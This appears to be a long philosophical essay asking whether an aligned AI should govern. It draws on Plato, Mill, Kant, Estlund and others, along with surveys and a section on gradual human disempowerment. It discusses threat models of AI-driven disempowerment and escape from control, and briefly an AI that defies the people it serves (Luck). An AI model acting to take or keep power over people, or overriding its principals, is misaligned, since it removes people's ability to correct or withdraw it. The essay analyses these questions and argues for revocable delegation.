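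The usual objections to rule by philosophers are that no philosopher knows enough and that power corrupts. Plato came to share the second worry. In the *Laws*, his last dialogue, a speaker warns that no human being can hold absolute power without becoming arrogant and unjust. He tells a story in which the god Kronos put superior spirits in charge of human cities, for the same reason that people do not put oxen in charge of oxen. An aligned AI that governed better than any human would be about as close to those spirits as anyone could build.

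Comparing government to steering a ship assumes that everyone aboard wants to reach the same port. Plato thought philosophers could know what was good, so he treated the choice of port as a matter of knowledge too. Someone who doubts this can leave the steering to the navigator and still want the passengers to choose the port. But that concedes a great deal to Plato, because most of the work of government is deciding how to reach goals that have already been chosen.

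### Mill on the good despot

The best-known reply to this kind of argument comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill answers the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. For the sake of argument, he grants the despot good laws, honest judges and light taxes. He calls this a huge concession, because the despot would have to follow every branch of administration in every district, in a 24-hour day. A machine could do that. But Mill thought that even a despot who succeeded would be one man "of superhuman mental activity" in charge of a mentally passive people.

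Mill argued that few people will take the trouble to think about public questions if their thoughts can have no effect. They will still use their intelligence at home and at work, and there may be good scientists and officials, but the public will know about politics only what people know about tools they have never handled. Their sympathies will narrow too, because someone who has nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it. Mill therefore considered a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in any fairly advanced country. He thought the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans too feeble to resist the cruelty of Tiberius.

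Some modern evidence supports the first step. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that surveys people around the world about AI, asked what stopped them from having a say in community decisions. Nearly half (48.7%) said a main obstacle was that their view would not change anything. This fits Mill's account of motivation, but people may give that reason to excuse laziness, and it doesn't show that they become duller or less kind. Mill's own historical evidence is poor. Much of it is contempt for "Oriental" peoples, who he thought had stagnated under despots.

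An aligned machine also avoids some of Mill's objections. It would not be succeeded by a tyrant like Tiberius, as long as it stayed aligned. It could also educate people in public affairs, though Mill argued that any real education under a despot leads people to demand control of their own actions. An aligned AI would hand power back if people demanded it, whereas a human despot might refuse. The danger is that people never ask, either because they are content or because their education has failed, and it may be hard to tell which.

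Mill made an exception for temporary dictators who use their power to remove obstacles to freedom, as he believed Solon did in Athens. By that standard, Seattle could let a machine run its budget for five years during a financial crisis if the machine spent part of that time preparing people to take over again.

Mill's case for self-government is ultimately about results, because he counts the character of citizens as a result of government. If people governed by a machine stayed curious, public-spirited and able to judge, he would have much less reason to object.

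### Tocqueville on elected guardians

People could vote on who supervises the machine, but the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville was sceptical that elections would solve the kind of problem Mill described. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a new kind of oppression, for which he thought "despotism" and "tyranny" were the wrong words. A vast, mild power watches over citizens, foresees their needs and manages their main concerns. It would be like a parent if it prepared them for adulthood, but it keeps them in "perpetual childhood".

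Tocqueville thought such a power could exist alongside elections. Citizens would console themselves that they had chosen their guardians, but they would leave their dependence only long enough to pick a master. A Seattle council that votes yes or no every two years on a budget it cannot write is in much the same position. Tocqueville also argued that people who stop managing their small affairs lose the ability to choose well in large ones, which makes their vote worthless.

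He still thought elected guardians far better than ones who answer to nobody. His remedies included a free press, strong courts, private associations and local bodies of ordinary citizens with real administrative work to do.

Since 1840, governments have taken over pensions, schooling and much else that Tocqueville would have considered private, and their citizens have not become childlike in the way he predicted. Many of those citizens organised and won the vote during the same period. But these governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, so his prediction has never been tested under a government that could do without them.

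### Kant on paternal government

Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), objects to paternalistic government regardless of how it affects people's characters. He calls it "the greatest conceivable despotism" for a government to treat its subjects as a father treats children who can't tell what is good for them, even if the ruler is kind. He argues that people disagree about what happiness is, so nobody may force their own idea of it on others. The purpose of law, in his view, is to protect each person's freedom as far as it is compatible with everyone else's.

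This is an argument against a machine that assigns people careers for their own good, but less clearly against one that collects taxes, settles disputes and otherwise leaves people alone. Kant's test for a just law is whether a whole people *could* agree to it, not whether they did. A war tax that falls on everyone in proportion passes even if most people think the war unnecessary, but one that arbitrarily exempts some landowners fails. An AI system could apply this test to proposed laws, perhaps more consistently than a parliament would.

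Kant adds that no individual's will can legislate for everyone, because any will other than the united will of the people could wrong someone. However, he denied the vote to women, servants and shop assistants, so most of the people had no part in that united will. Taylor, a political theorist at the University of California, Davis, argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolute monarchs, though as part of a transition to democracy that the monarch would begin. Kant's principles therefore seem to rule out a machine that decides what is good for people, and probably any permanent machine ruler. They don't seem to rule out a temporary one that keeps a fair legal order while people prepare to govern themselves.

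### A master who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old republican idea of freedom, called *non-domination*, in which people are free only if they are not subject to another's unchecked power. People under such power are unfree even if whoever holds it chooses not to interfere with them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this idea to AI.

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without having to answer to them.
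2. A superintelligent AI would have that power, even if it never used it.
3. Therefore people who lived under such an AI would not be free.

Sparrow accepts that a state can coerce people without dominating them, provided it justifies itself in terms that citizens accept and they can restrain it if they are unconvinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. He writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets," and argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate people however kind it was, because it could defeat any attempt to restrain it.

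Sparrow argues that even with a friendly AI, people would keep their freedom only if it were incapable of acting against them, because an AI that never wants to harm anyone still could if it wanted to. He doubts that anyone could build an AI with such limits, and questions whether it would really be an agent.

Defenders of machine government can use this last doubt. If Seattle's budget system has no will of its own, it can't dominate anyone, any more than the weather can. The person who writes its instructions might dominate the residents, but if nobody can change the instructions, the residents have no master. They still wouldn't be governing themselves, so non-domination doesn't explain everything that people lose when they lose control.

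*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) objects that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope there is no God, because even a perfectly good God would have power over people that they could not check. Luck thinks the mistake is to want complete freedom. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to attack every advanced alien civilisation, and argues that an AI able to stop this would be better than one that could not. In his view, people should want as much freedom as possible while still leaving someone able to stop them for the right reasons, as parents can stop their children.

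The example supports giving an AI the power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than the power to govern. A city could consistently want both a machine that would refuse to help with a massacre and the right to write its own budget. Luck's AI is also not aligned, because it defies the people it serves.

Machine government might even reduce domination in daily life. Pettit's informal test for freedom from domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Dana, whose benefit payments depend on a caseworker's goodwill, may find that hard. She would have no reason to flatter a machine that applied the same rules to everyone.

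Strict non-domination may be impossible, though. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of people can always overpower an individual, whatever the law says. A republican can reply that thousands of people would have to cooperate, which is hard. A single system that ran the police, the courts and the budget would not face that difficulty. People therefore have good reason to insist on being able to withdraw what they delegate, but little reason to object to a machine they could replace next year without great hardship.

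### Why an expert is not a boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund attacks a different step in Plato's argument. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but she has no right to operate if he refuses. Estlund's view gives the following argument about AI.

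1. Nobody has authority over others unless every reasonable person could accept the justification for it.
2. Some reasonable people would not accept that an AI system is the best judge of political questions.
3. Therefore an AI's better judgment does not by itself give it authority.

Estlund uses the term "qualified" points of view, while this version refers to "reasonable" people. The disagreement in the second premise could shrink as evidence accumulates. No reasonable person now thinks that grandmasters play better than Stockfish, and if an AI forecast revenue better than the council for thirty years, it might be just as unreasonable to trust the council's forecasts over the AI's. But a record of good forecasts would not settle how much a library is worth compared with a shelter.

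Another of Estlund's examples poses a problem for his view. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. Estlund thinks the passenger has to obey even if he never agreed to, because it would be wrong to refuse. If an AI government could save many lives, perhaps refusing its rule would be wrong too. However, the flight attendant has authority only during the emergency, not over the rest of the passenger's life.

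Even if Estlund's argument succeeds, it might not undermine the authority of Seattle's system, which comes from the ordinance the council passed. The system's skill was only the council's reason for passing it. The argument rules out imposing machine government on an unwilling public on the grounds that the machine knows best, but it leaves open whether a willing public may choose such a government.

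### Taking part

A third view is that governing together has value in itself, whatever the results.

1. People have reason to value making the decisions that shape their common life.
2. Under an AI government, they would no longer make those decisions.
3. Therefore they would lose something valuable even if the decisions improved.

Manuel Quezon, a Filipino leader under American colonial rule, said he would prefer a government "run like hell by Filipinos" to one "run like heaven by Americans". Many people easily understand this preference, but Quezon was objecting to foreigners who considered themselves superior, so he may have been motivated more by hatred of subordination than by love of taking part in government.

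Many modern defences of democracy have the same ambiguity. In *Rule Over None* (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters largely because it prevents some people from being the inferiors of others. If a machine made every public decision, all residents would have equal influence because none of them would have any. They could complain of inequality only if some of them had special access to the machine, or if the machine itself counted as their superior.

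The case for self-government therefore has to rest on the value of making something together. A village choir that played a perfect recording at its concerts would sound better, but its members would have given up the singing they joined to do. Members of a council, a jury or a parents' association may feel the same about their work. But a badly run benefits office can do far more harm than a bad choir, such as leaving people without rent money. Taking part in government may be valuable in itself and still not justify that harm.

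Krook denies that any reward could make up for a loss of autonomy, and gives the example of the "happy slave". Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy, and nobody now accepts this as a defence of slavery. But Krook also reports that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy, so the example mainly shows that the slaveholders' claim was false. Slavery also took away people's control over their bodies, families and work, so the example is a poor guide to a society that takes away only people's part in government.

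### Judging a government by its results

Richard Arneson, a philosopher who defends a purely instrumental view of democracy, thinks nobody has a basic right to political power. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he treats a vote as a small share of power over other people, which must be justified by how well the arrangement protects everyone's rights and interests over time. Parents, similarly, have authority over a child for the child's sake, and would have no claim to it if their control did the child serious harm. On this view, if a machine protected people better than voters could, voters would have no grounds for complaint about losing their power.

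The case for AI government is stronger when we consider who is harmed by self-government. Suppose a country kept human control of its hospitals, knowing that an AI system would save 5,000 more lives a year. Those who died would include children, who have no vote, and people too ill to attend a meeting. Their families could fairly ask why other people's participation in government justified these deaths.

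Each citizen also seems to have very little to give up. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter in the 2008 presidential election had, on average, a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result. People also live under many decisions they had no part in. Nobody alive voted to ratify the United States Constitution, and Seattle residents whose council members opposed the budget are still bound by it. In the survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 45.8% of respondents felt their opinion mattered only a little or not at all, even in the setting that mattered most to them.

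But while one Seattle resident who gives up her vote almost never changes the result, nobody can remove a bad council if all the residents give up theirs. So even though each person loses little by giving up her vote alone, a people can lose a great deal when it stops governing itself.

Instrumentalists also have their own reason to want delegation to be revocable. Suppose an AI health ministry saves 1,000 more lives a year than a human one, and keeping human staff ready to take over uses money that would have saved 50. If each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that would kill 10,000 people unless the staff stepped in, keeping them ready saves an average of 100 lives a year, twice as many as the money would have saved otherwise. Even an aligned system could have such a fault, because a system with good aims can still make mistakes.

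This calculation justifies keeping human control as insurance. If the risk fell to one in a thousand, readiness would save only ten lives a year, and an instrumentalist would dismiss the staff. Someone who values self-government for itself would still want people to take part. The two could agree on many policies while AI was unreliable, but they would disagree more as it improved.

### The comparison with central banks and courts

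Democracies already put unelected experts in charge of important decisions. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before elections. The government still chooses the target, currently 2% inflation, and a committee of nine decides how to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. Parliament could repeal the law that gives the Bank this power, and the Treasury could go back to setting rates.

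A city could treat an AI system similarly. The council would choose the aims, the AI would choose the means and publish its reasons, and outside experts would check for mistakes. If this arrangement counts as self-government when a committee of economists sets interest rates, it is hard to see why it must stop counting when an AI makes the decisions.

The comparison has limits, because other economists could judge the committee's work or take it over, while people might be unable to do either with a superhuman machine's work. The Bank also controls only a few policy instruments. A country that delegated interest rates, taxes, benefits, policing and the drafting of laws would have little left to govern, though each step might look no worse than creating a central bank.

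Some delegations are already hard to reverse. EU treaties guarantee the European Central Bank's independence, and changing them requires every member state to agree. Court rulings can be hard to overturn too. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and it took until 1913 to amend the Constitution to allow one. Democracies evidently tolerate delegation that can take many years to undo. But the Americans who wanted an income tax could still campaign, win elections and eventually change the Constitution themselves.

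### Consent and later generations

Suppose a country debated for years and then voted by a large majority to let a machine govern. The supporters would have consented to its rule, and the opponents would be in the same position as anyone who loses a vote. But within a century nearly everyone who voted would be dead, and their descendants would live under a government they had never chosen and might be unable to remove.

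John Locke wrote in the 17th century that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement. Thomas Jefferson tried to turn this into a rule in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He used mortality tables to work out that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that expiry dates would cause constant uncertainty, and that later generations benefit from what earlier ones build. He thought people could tacitly consent to laws by leaving them in place.

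Tacit consent means something only if people could change the law. Kant argued that nobody can sign away all their rights, because the agreement would destroy the right to make contracts, on which it depends. He also thought that a whole people could never agree to a hereditary ruling class. A machine that nobody could remove would be much like a hereditary ruler to people born a hundred years after the vote. Even Jefferson's expiry date would not help them if nobody else knew how to run the country when the machine's authority lapsed.

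No generation chooses the world it inherits. Each leaves the next a language, borders and nuclear waste. If people today refused machine government, their descendants might inherit diseases that it would have cured, and they would not have consented to that either. This is a good reason to reject a rule that later generations must consent to everything that affects them. But it is still worse for them to inherit a government they can't change than one they can.

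Each new generation might approve of machine government, but people who have never governed may approve because they can't imagine doing anything else. Mill described a good despotism as one that forms people's minds so that they consent to the "abdication of their own energies". People who grow up in democracies also learn to approve of democracy, but they can vote to reduce their own power and later vote to take it back. So consent can justify machine government to the people who give it, but it remains a justification over time only if they and their descendants can withdraw it.

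### What people say they would accept

How many people appear to want machine government depends heavily on the survey question. In January 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. In the European countries, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in Britain were opposed.

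In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project asked people in several rounds of its Global Dialogues whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, nearly 38% agreed in the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. The project's own *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly from round to round between March and August. It attributes the belief to "the global public", although only a minority held it.

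The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the year, gives a higher figure, 58%, for people who think AI could decide better. The figure probably comes from confusing two questions. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) quotes the project's findings as 58% for people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives and 37% for those who think AI could decide better. Agnew, the project's research director, also gives 37%. The 58% may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in chatbots.

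In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project asked more directly about giving up decisions. It found that 36.6% still agreed that AI could make better decisions than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like to handle community decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them.

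If the same people answered both questions, about nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better did not choose to let it decide. They may distrust AI in other ways, or they may dislike having anyone decide for them, since only 8.4% wanted another person to do so. Their answers are consistent with Estlund's distinction between being an expert and being the boss.

Another question was about AI that makes more accurate decisions than people. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that people should decide because they are the ones affected.

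These participants don't represent the world's population. The project recruited them online, 67% were under 35, and the project itself warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Specialists may share the reluctance. At a workshop on AI and democracy, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, 57 participants voted on 33 statements. They most often rejected the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. But that statement also makes an unflattering claim about people, and some participants may have rejected only that claim.

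None of these answers amounts to consent or to a binding refusal. Participants did not know which system would govern them, who would own it or how they could get rid of it. They were also comparing an imagined machine with politicians they knew. Those who said "never" and those who said yes might change their minds after ten years of better services or one bad decision. A vote by a city's residents to keep an AI budget system would mean more than these answers if the city had used the system for several years and still had staff who could replace it.

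## Comfort without power: the comparison with pampered aristocrats

Suppose a people has permanently handed over its government and economy to AI systems, which run both well. Everyone has money, good health and plenty of free time. The AI systems decide what factories make, how courts rule and whether the country goes to war. People still choose their meals, friends and hobbies, but nothing they decide affects how society runs. One could call them pampered aristocrats, because they live off an economy they neither work in nor direct.

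Their comfort might not last, since people whom nobody needs may be unable to defend what they have. Even if it lasted, it might still leave out something important. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* observes that people who fear that AI will take their jobs mostly worry about poverty and losing meaning, and argues that more of them should worry about disempowerment. A generous income would end poverty, and a good hobby might supply meaning, but neither would restore the leverage people had when others needed their work.

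### How aristocrats lost their position

Most historical aristocrats had a lot of power. European nobles commanded troops, judged their tenants and sat in parliaments. In the 1870s roughly 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and the House of Lords could block almost any law. Aristocrats were comfortable largely because they were powerful, so they are a poor model for people who have comfort without power.

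The nobles at the court of Louis XIV are a closer match, because the king gave much of the work of government to talented commoners. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes the memoirs of one of these nobles, the duc de Saint-Simon, who spent much of his life disputing questions such as which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes.

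Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that this arrangement made people hate the French nobility. Peasants had put up with paying a lord who governed and protected them. By the 18th century royal officials did the governing, but the nobles still collected their dues and avoided many taxes. In August 1789 the National Assembly abolished many of their privileges, and the following June it abolished hereditary nobility.

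Japan's samurai lost their income after the state stopped needing them. They were a hereditary warrior class who lived on stipends, which cost the new imperial government about a third of its revenue. In 1873 the government began conscripting ordinary men. Three years later it replaced the stipends with bonds, and many samurai could not live on the interest. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. Most of the leaders who ended the stipends were former samurai, so having members of their own class in charge did little to protect the samurai.

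British landowners did better than the samurai. Cheap imported grain more than halved the price of wheat between 1877 and 1894, which reduced farm rents, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, but many families stayed rich. In *Who Owns England?* (2019), the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of the country's land. The landowners had property that courts would defend, whereas the samurai depended on a payment that the government could stop. In an automated economy, people living on a state income would be more like the samurai, and those living on shares would be more like the landowners.

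The comparison is limited because aristocrats lost their position to other people, who resented them and wanted what they had, whereas aligned machines would feel no resentment and want nothing for themselves. The danger would come instead from other people who gave the machines orders, or from competition that rewarded spending less on people.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth could hide relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose economic influence. Output and incomes might rise for years while almost all economic activity shifted towards building computers and running calculations that no person understood or wanted. They would consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources.

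They see a similar pattern in culture. Many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools, wider audiences and stronger links with other peoples than before, yet their cultures are marginal within modern states. A culture can therefore flourish while having little influence. The example is not reassuring about security, because these peoples became marginal through conquest and the loss of their land.

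Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities, could also happen if businesses stopped maintaining the supply chains that people need. Virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs could remain cheap while food and housing became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, who neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them.

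David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, expects things to look very good for the average person at first. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted almost every good and service would become cheaper, perhaps for a long time. But he feared that people would eventually have to compete for sympathy with far more interesting and charismatic beings, and that those running the government might not think people deserved good outcomes.

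### Would owning capital keep people safe?

If people owned the machines, they might live on the profits even if nobody needed their work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would keep them in control for long. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and still lost their dominance within one or two centuries.

Millidge gives several reasons. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, grew much faster than the value of farmland. Landowners could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth happened in new firms that were closed to outside investors or needed little outside money. They also didn't know what a factory on a given site would earn, so they could not charge a rent that captured all the profit. Farm yields were easier to predict, so landowners had been able to take most of what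 a tenant produced. Finally, managers usually know more about a firm than investors do and have more control over it.

Millidge calls the gains that go to newcomers "leakage", and a simple model shows its effect. Suppose the original owners reinvest everything, and the economy keeps doubling. Each time, a fraction L of the gains on their capital goes to newcomers instead. The owners' wealth then grows by a factor of 2 − L per doubling while the economy grows by a factor of 2, so after n doublings their share of the economy is

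(1 − L/2)^n

The table shows the position after ten doublings, when the economy is 1,024 times its original size.

| Gains that go to newcomers | Original owners' share | Growth in owners' wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 times |
| 90% | 0.25% | 2.6 times |

Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If they captured half, the owners would be 58 times richer but own little of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. He likewise expects most people to live far better than today but have little control.

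However, a relative loss can become an absolute one for goods in fixed supply. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, owners who were 58 times richer could buy only 5.6% as much land as before. Families that already owned their homes would be much safer. People who started with no capital would gain nothing from its growth, and the poorer half of the world's adults owned only about 2% of all wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*.

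Millidge's argument assumes that the newcomers are independent AI agents that build up their own capital. If the law prevented AI systems from owning property, all the leakage would go to other people, such as the founders of new companies. Humans would then still own the whole economy, though a few of them might own most of it.

Governments could also own shares on everyone's behalf. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares for a country of fewer than six million people. A fund like this would miss many of the private start-ups that worry Millidge, but a government could require every new company to give it some shares, which no private investor can do.

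Ownership depends on someone to enforce it. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that even billionaires would be helpless against the state once machines did all the work. The old aristocracy supplied officers for the army, but the state would not need billionaires for this because machines could plan and fight its wars. In a war for survival, the state might seize the owners' factories and arrest anyone who objected. Generals and members of Congress would then sit on the board of an arms company, and the AI running it would continue building missiles.

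The essay considers the objection that countries with secure property rights outperform countries that seize wealth. It attributes the difference to people working and investing less when they expect the state to take the proceeds. An obedient machine would work just as hard after a seizure, so the state would lose nothing by it.

Wartime governments do not always get their way, though. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, the Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills. But Truman's government needed the cooperation of managers, workers and soldiers who might have objected if he had defied the court, whereas a government with automated factories and an automated army would not need their cooperation.

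The best remaining protection would be an AI police force that refused unlawful orders, including orders to seize property. In the essay's scenario, the machines obey whoever holds office, so they are aligned with the government rather than with property owners or the public. If people instead designed the machines to refuse unlawful orders, property could be safer than it is today, because such a police force could not be frightened or bribed.

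People should settle this early if, as *The Intelligence Curse* argues, the powerful will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI produces the wealth.

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about depending on clever agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argues that the fear of automated agents escaping human control doesn't fit what economists know about agents who fail their employers. He imagines a rich child, perhaps a young king or queen, who must choose someone to manage a fortune, and finds it far from obvious that a more capable manager would leave the child worse off. But a child monarch will grow up, and meanwhile has courts, rival advisers and adult relatives who can judge the manager's work. People who relied on superhuman managers might have only other machines to judge them.

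### A machine that gets the results

If machines and the law guaranteed everyone's comfort forever, many people would see no further problem. Wiblin, introducing Duvenaud's interview for 80,000 Hours, said that some readers thought gradual disempowerment was likely but not necessarily undesirable.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether anything matters besides how our lives feel from the inside. He imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. They might feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know it was an illusion. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually do things, not just feel that they have done them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people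 could build.

Refusing may partly reflect a preference for the life people already have. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could leave. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and 87% did when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. The samples were small and the choice was imaginary, but the results suggest that people value reality without putting it above everything else.

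The friends of people under machine government, and the novels they wrote, would be real, so Nozick's less famous *result machine* fits their case better than his experience machine. It produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. A person who wanted to reduce poverty could press a button, and poverty would really fall. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

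For many results, this objection isn't a good reason to refuse a machine's help. A father whose daughter has leukaemia wants her to recover, and would be selfish to turn down a machine's cure so that he could find one himself. But he might reasonably refuse to let a machine raise her, even if it would do so better than he could, because he wants to be her father as well as to see her grow up well. So the objection has force when taking part is one of the things a person wants.

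### The humans of the Culture

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks imagined a secure and comfortable future in his novels about the Culture, an interstellar civilisation with no poverty and almost no laws. Vast AI systems called Minds run its ships and habitats, and its human citizens spend their long lives on sport, art, sex and travel. The humans also vote on major questions, such as whether to go to war.

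In his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the Culture's main characters are the Minds rather than the humans. Its people are free and happy, but the Minds do almost everything that matters to its future. Yudkowsky thought that humans would lose something by living beside people so far above them, even kind ones. He preferred that the first very powerful AI not be a person, so that it could protect humanity without taking over the leading role.

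Few people have much influence over the future of civilisation even now. A nurse in Manila does not expect to have any, and may not mind. Under AI governance she would lose something more indirect. She would no longer belong to a species whose members shape its future, or be able, in principle, to be one of those who do. Some people would care about this as others care about their country's independence, but it is hard to see why a person who did not care would be making a mistake.

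Making the AI an impersonal tool probably wouldn't remove the problem either. If a machine with no inner life wrote Seattle's budget better than anyone could, residents would have no rival to envy, but they would have just as little to do.

Banks saw the difficulty himself. The hero of *The Player of Games* (1988) is one of the Culture's best game players and is bored with winning games that don't matter. The Minds send him to a cruel empire where a game decides who becomes emperor. He regains his enthusiasm there, but his games have real consequences only because the Minds are using him to bring the empire down.

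### Games and chosen projects

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and raise their children. In *deep redundancy*, even these efforts are unnecessary, because a pill keeps people fit, a device gives them knowledge directly, and a robot looks after children better than their parents do.

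Bostrom thinks much of value would survive even then. People could feel intense pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty and truth. They could do things for their own sake and give themselves artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain without help. They could also get purposes from other people and from traditions. For example, a woman who promised her dying grandmother that she would sing at the funeral herself could not keep that promise by having a machine sing instead.

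The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end, but he worries that automation outside work cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People could respond by merging with machines to keep up with them. Danaher prefers what he calls a *virtual utopia*, in which people give up trying to control the world's important outcomes and devote themselves to games, crafts and other projects with low stakes. They would know that they were playing, and their skills, friendships and moral choices would be real. Despite the name, they would not live in a simulation.

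Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but choose to use a club. Suits thought that people with everything they needed would have nothing left to do except play games. He also imagined some of them deciding that a life of games was not worth living, and persuading themselves that their games were useful work.

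The survival of chess supports Danaher's view. Players still spend years mastering a game that machines play far better, and they care intensely about winning. But chess can't show whether games would satisfy people who had nothing else, because almost all players have other things at stake in their lives, and professionals earn their living from the game.

### Which goods need real stakes

An activity has *real stakes* if what people do in it affects something they care about outside it, and nobody will put things right if they fail. Fighting a fire has real stakes, unlike playing a firefighting video game.

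| Good | Does it need real stakes? | Could people keep it under machine rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, beauty, humour | No | Yes |
| Skill and winning at games | No, though stakes may add to it | Yes |
| Friendship and love | Yes, since friends can hurt or fail each other | Yes, because the friend wants that person |
| Rescuing or providing for others | Yes | Mostly no |
| Making a people's collective choices | Yes | No |

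The heroism and purpose people find in rescuing others depend on something bad happening. Firefighters can be heroes only if buildings burn, and nobody should keep fires going to give them a purpose. If machines ended fires, firefighters would lose something valuable, but the people whose houses would have burned would gain far more.

Collective choices are different, because wealth does not make them unnecessary. A city with unlimited money still has to decide whether its waterfront should be a park or a row of theatres, how to treat animals, what to teach children and whom to honour with statues. Machines could decide these questions, but people would then have given up choices that still needed making and that they could have made themselves. This is the clearest case in which comfortable people without power would lack something that power could give them.

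### People who don't need to work

Collier looks for evidence about such lives in groups for whom paid work was unnecessary or unimportant. One group is upper-class women in a Midwestern American city, whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander described in 1984. They spent most of their free time on the boards of charities, hospitals and orchestras. About a third disliked this work but thought it socially necessary. One said that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying". The women had pleasant lives on the whole, but they mixed with a narrow range of people and spent much of their effort protecting their social position.

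The other is a working-class Italian-American neighbourhood of Boston in the 1950s, which the sociologist Herbert Gans studied. The men had jobs but took no status from them. Social life centred on relatives and old friends, who were warm and loyal but punished anyone who was different, including boys who did too well at school. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, its residents repeatedly failed to organise against the plan.

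Collier concludes that people can live meaningful lives without work but not without respect. Work lets them earn respect for what they do. Without work, they may fall back on family and rank, which makes a society less equal and less free. This is plausible, but evidence from a few communities can't establish it, and both groups lived in a world where others worked. A society might also find new ways for people to earn respect, through sport, art or local politics.

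Russell's *In Praise of Idleness* was more optimistic. He blamed the belief that work is virtuous for a great deal of harm, and thought the road to happiness lay in "an organized diminution of work". He wanted a four-hour day, which he thought would leave people the energy for science, painting and politics. He admitted that the old leisure class had produced one Darwin and tens of thousands of country gentlemen who thought about little except fox-hunting, but he expected better from people who had a good education and still did some work.

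Studies conflict on whether retirement harms health. Dave, Rashad and Spasojevic (2008) found that Americans' mental health was 6–9% worse over the six years after they retired, while Coe and Zamarro (2011) found that retirement improved Europeans' general health. It is hard to separate the effects of retirement from those of the illnesses that lead people to retire. A German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) is more informative. People who had jobs were about as satisfied with life after they retired as before, but unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their days hardly changed. They had moved from a group that society expects to work to one that it does not. If nobody worked, much of the shame of not working might disappear.

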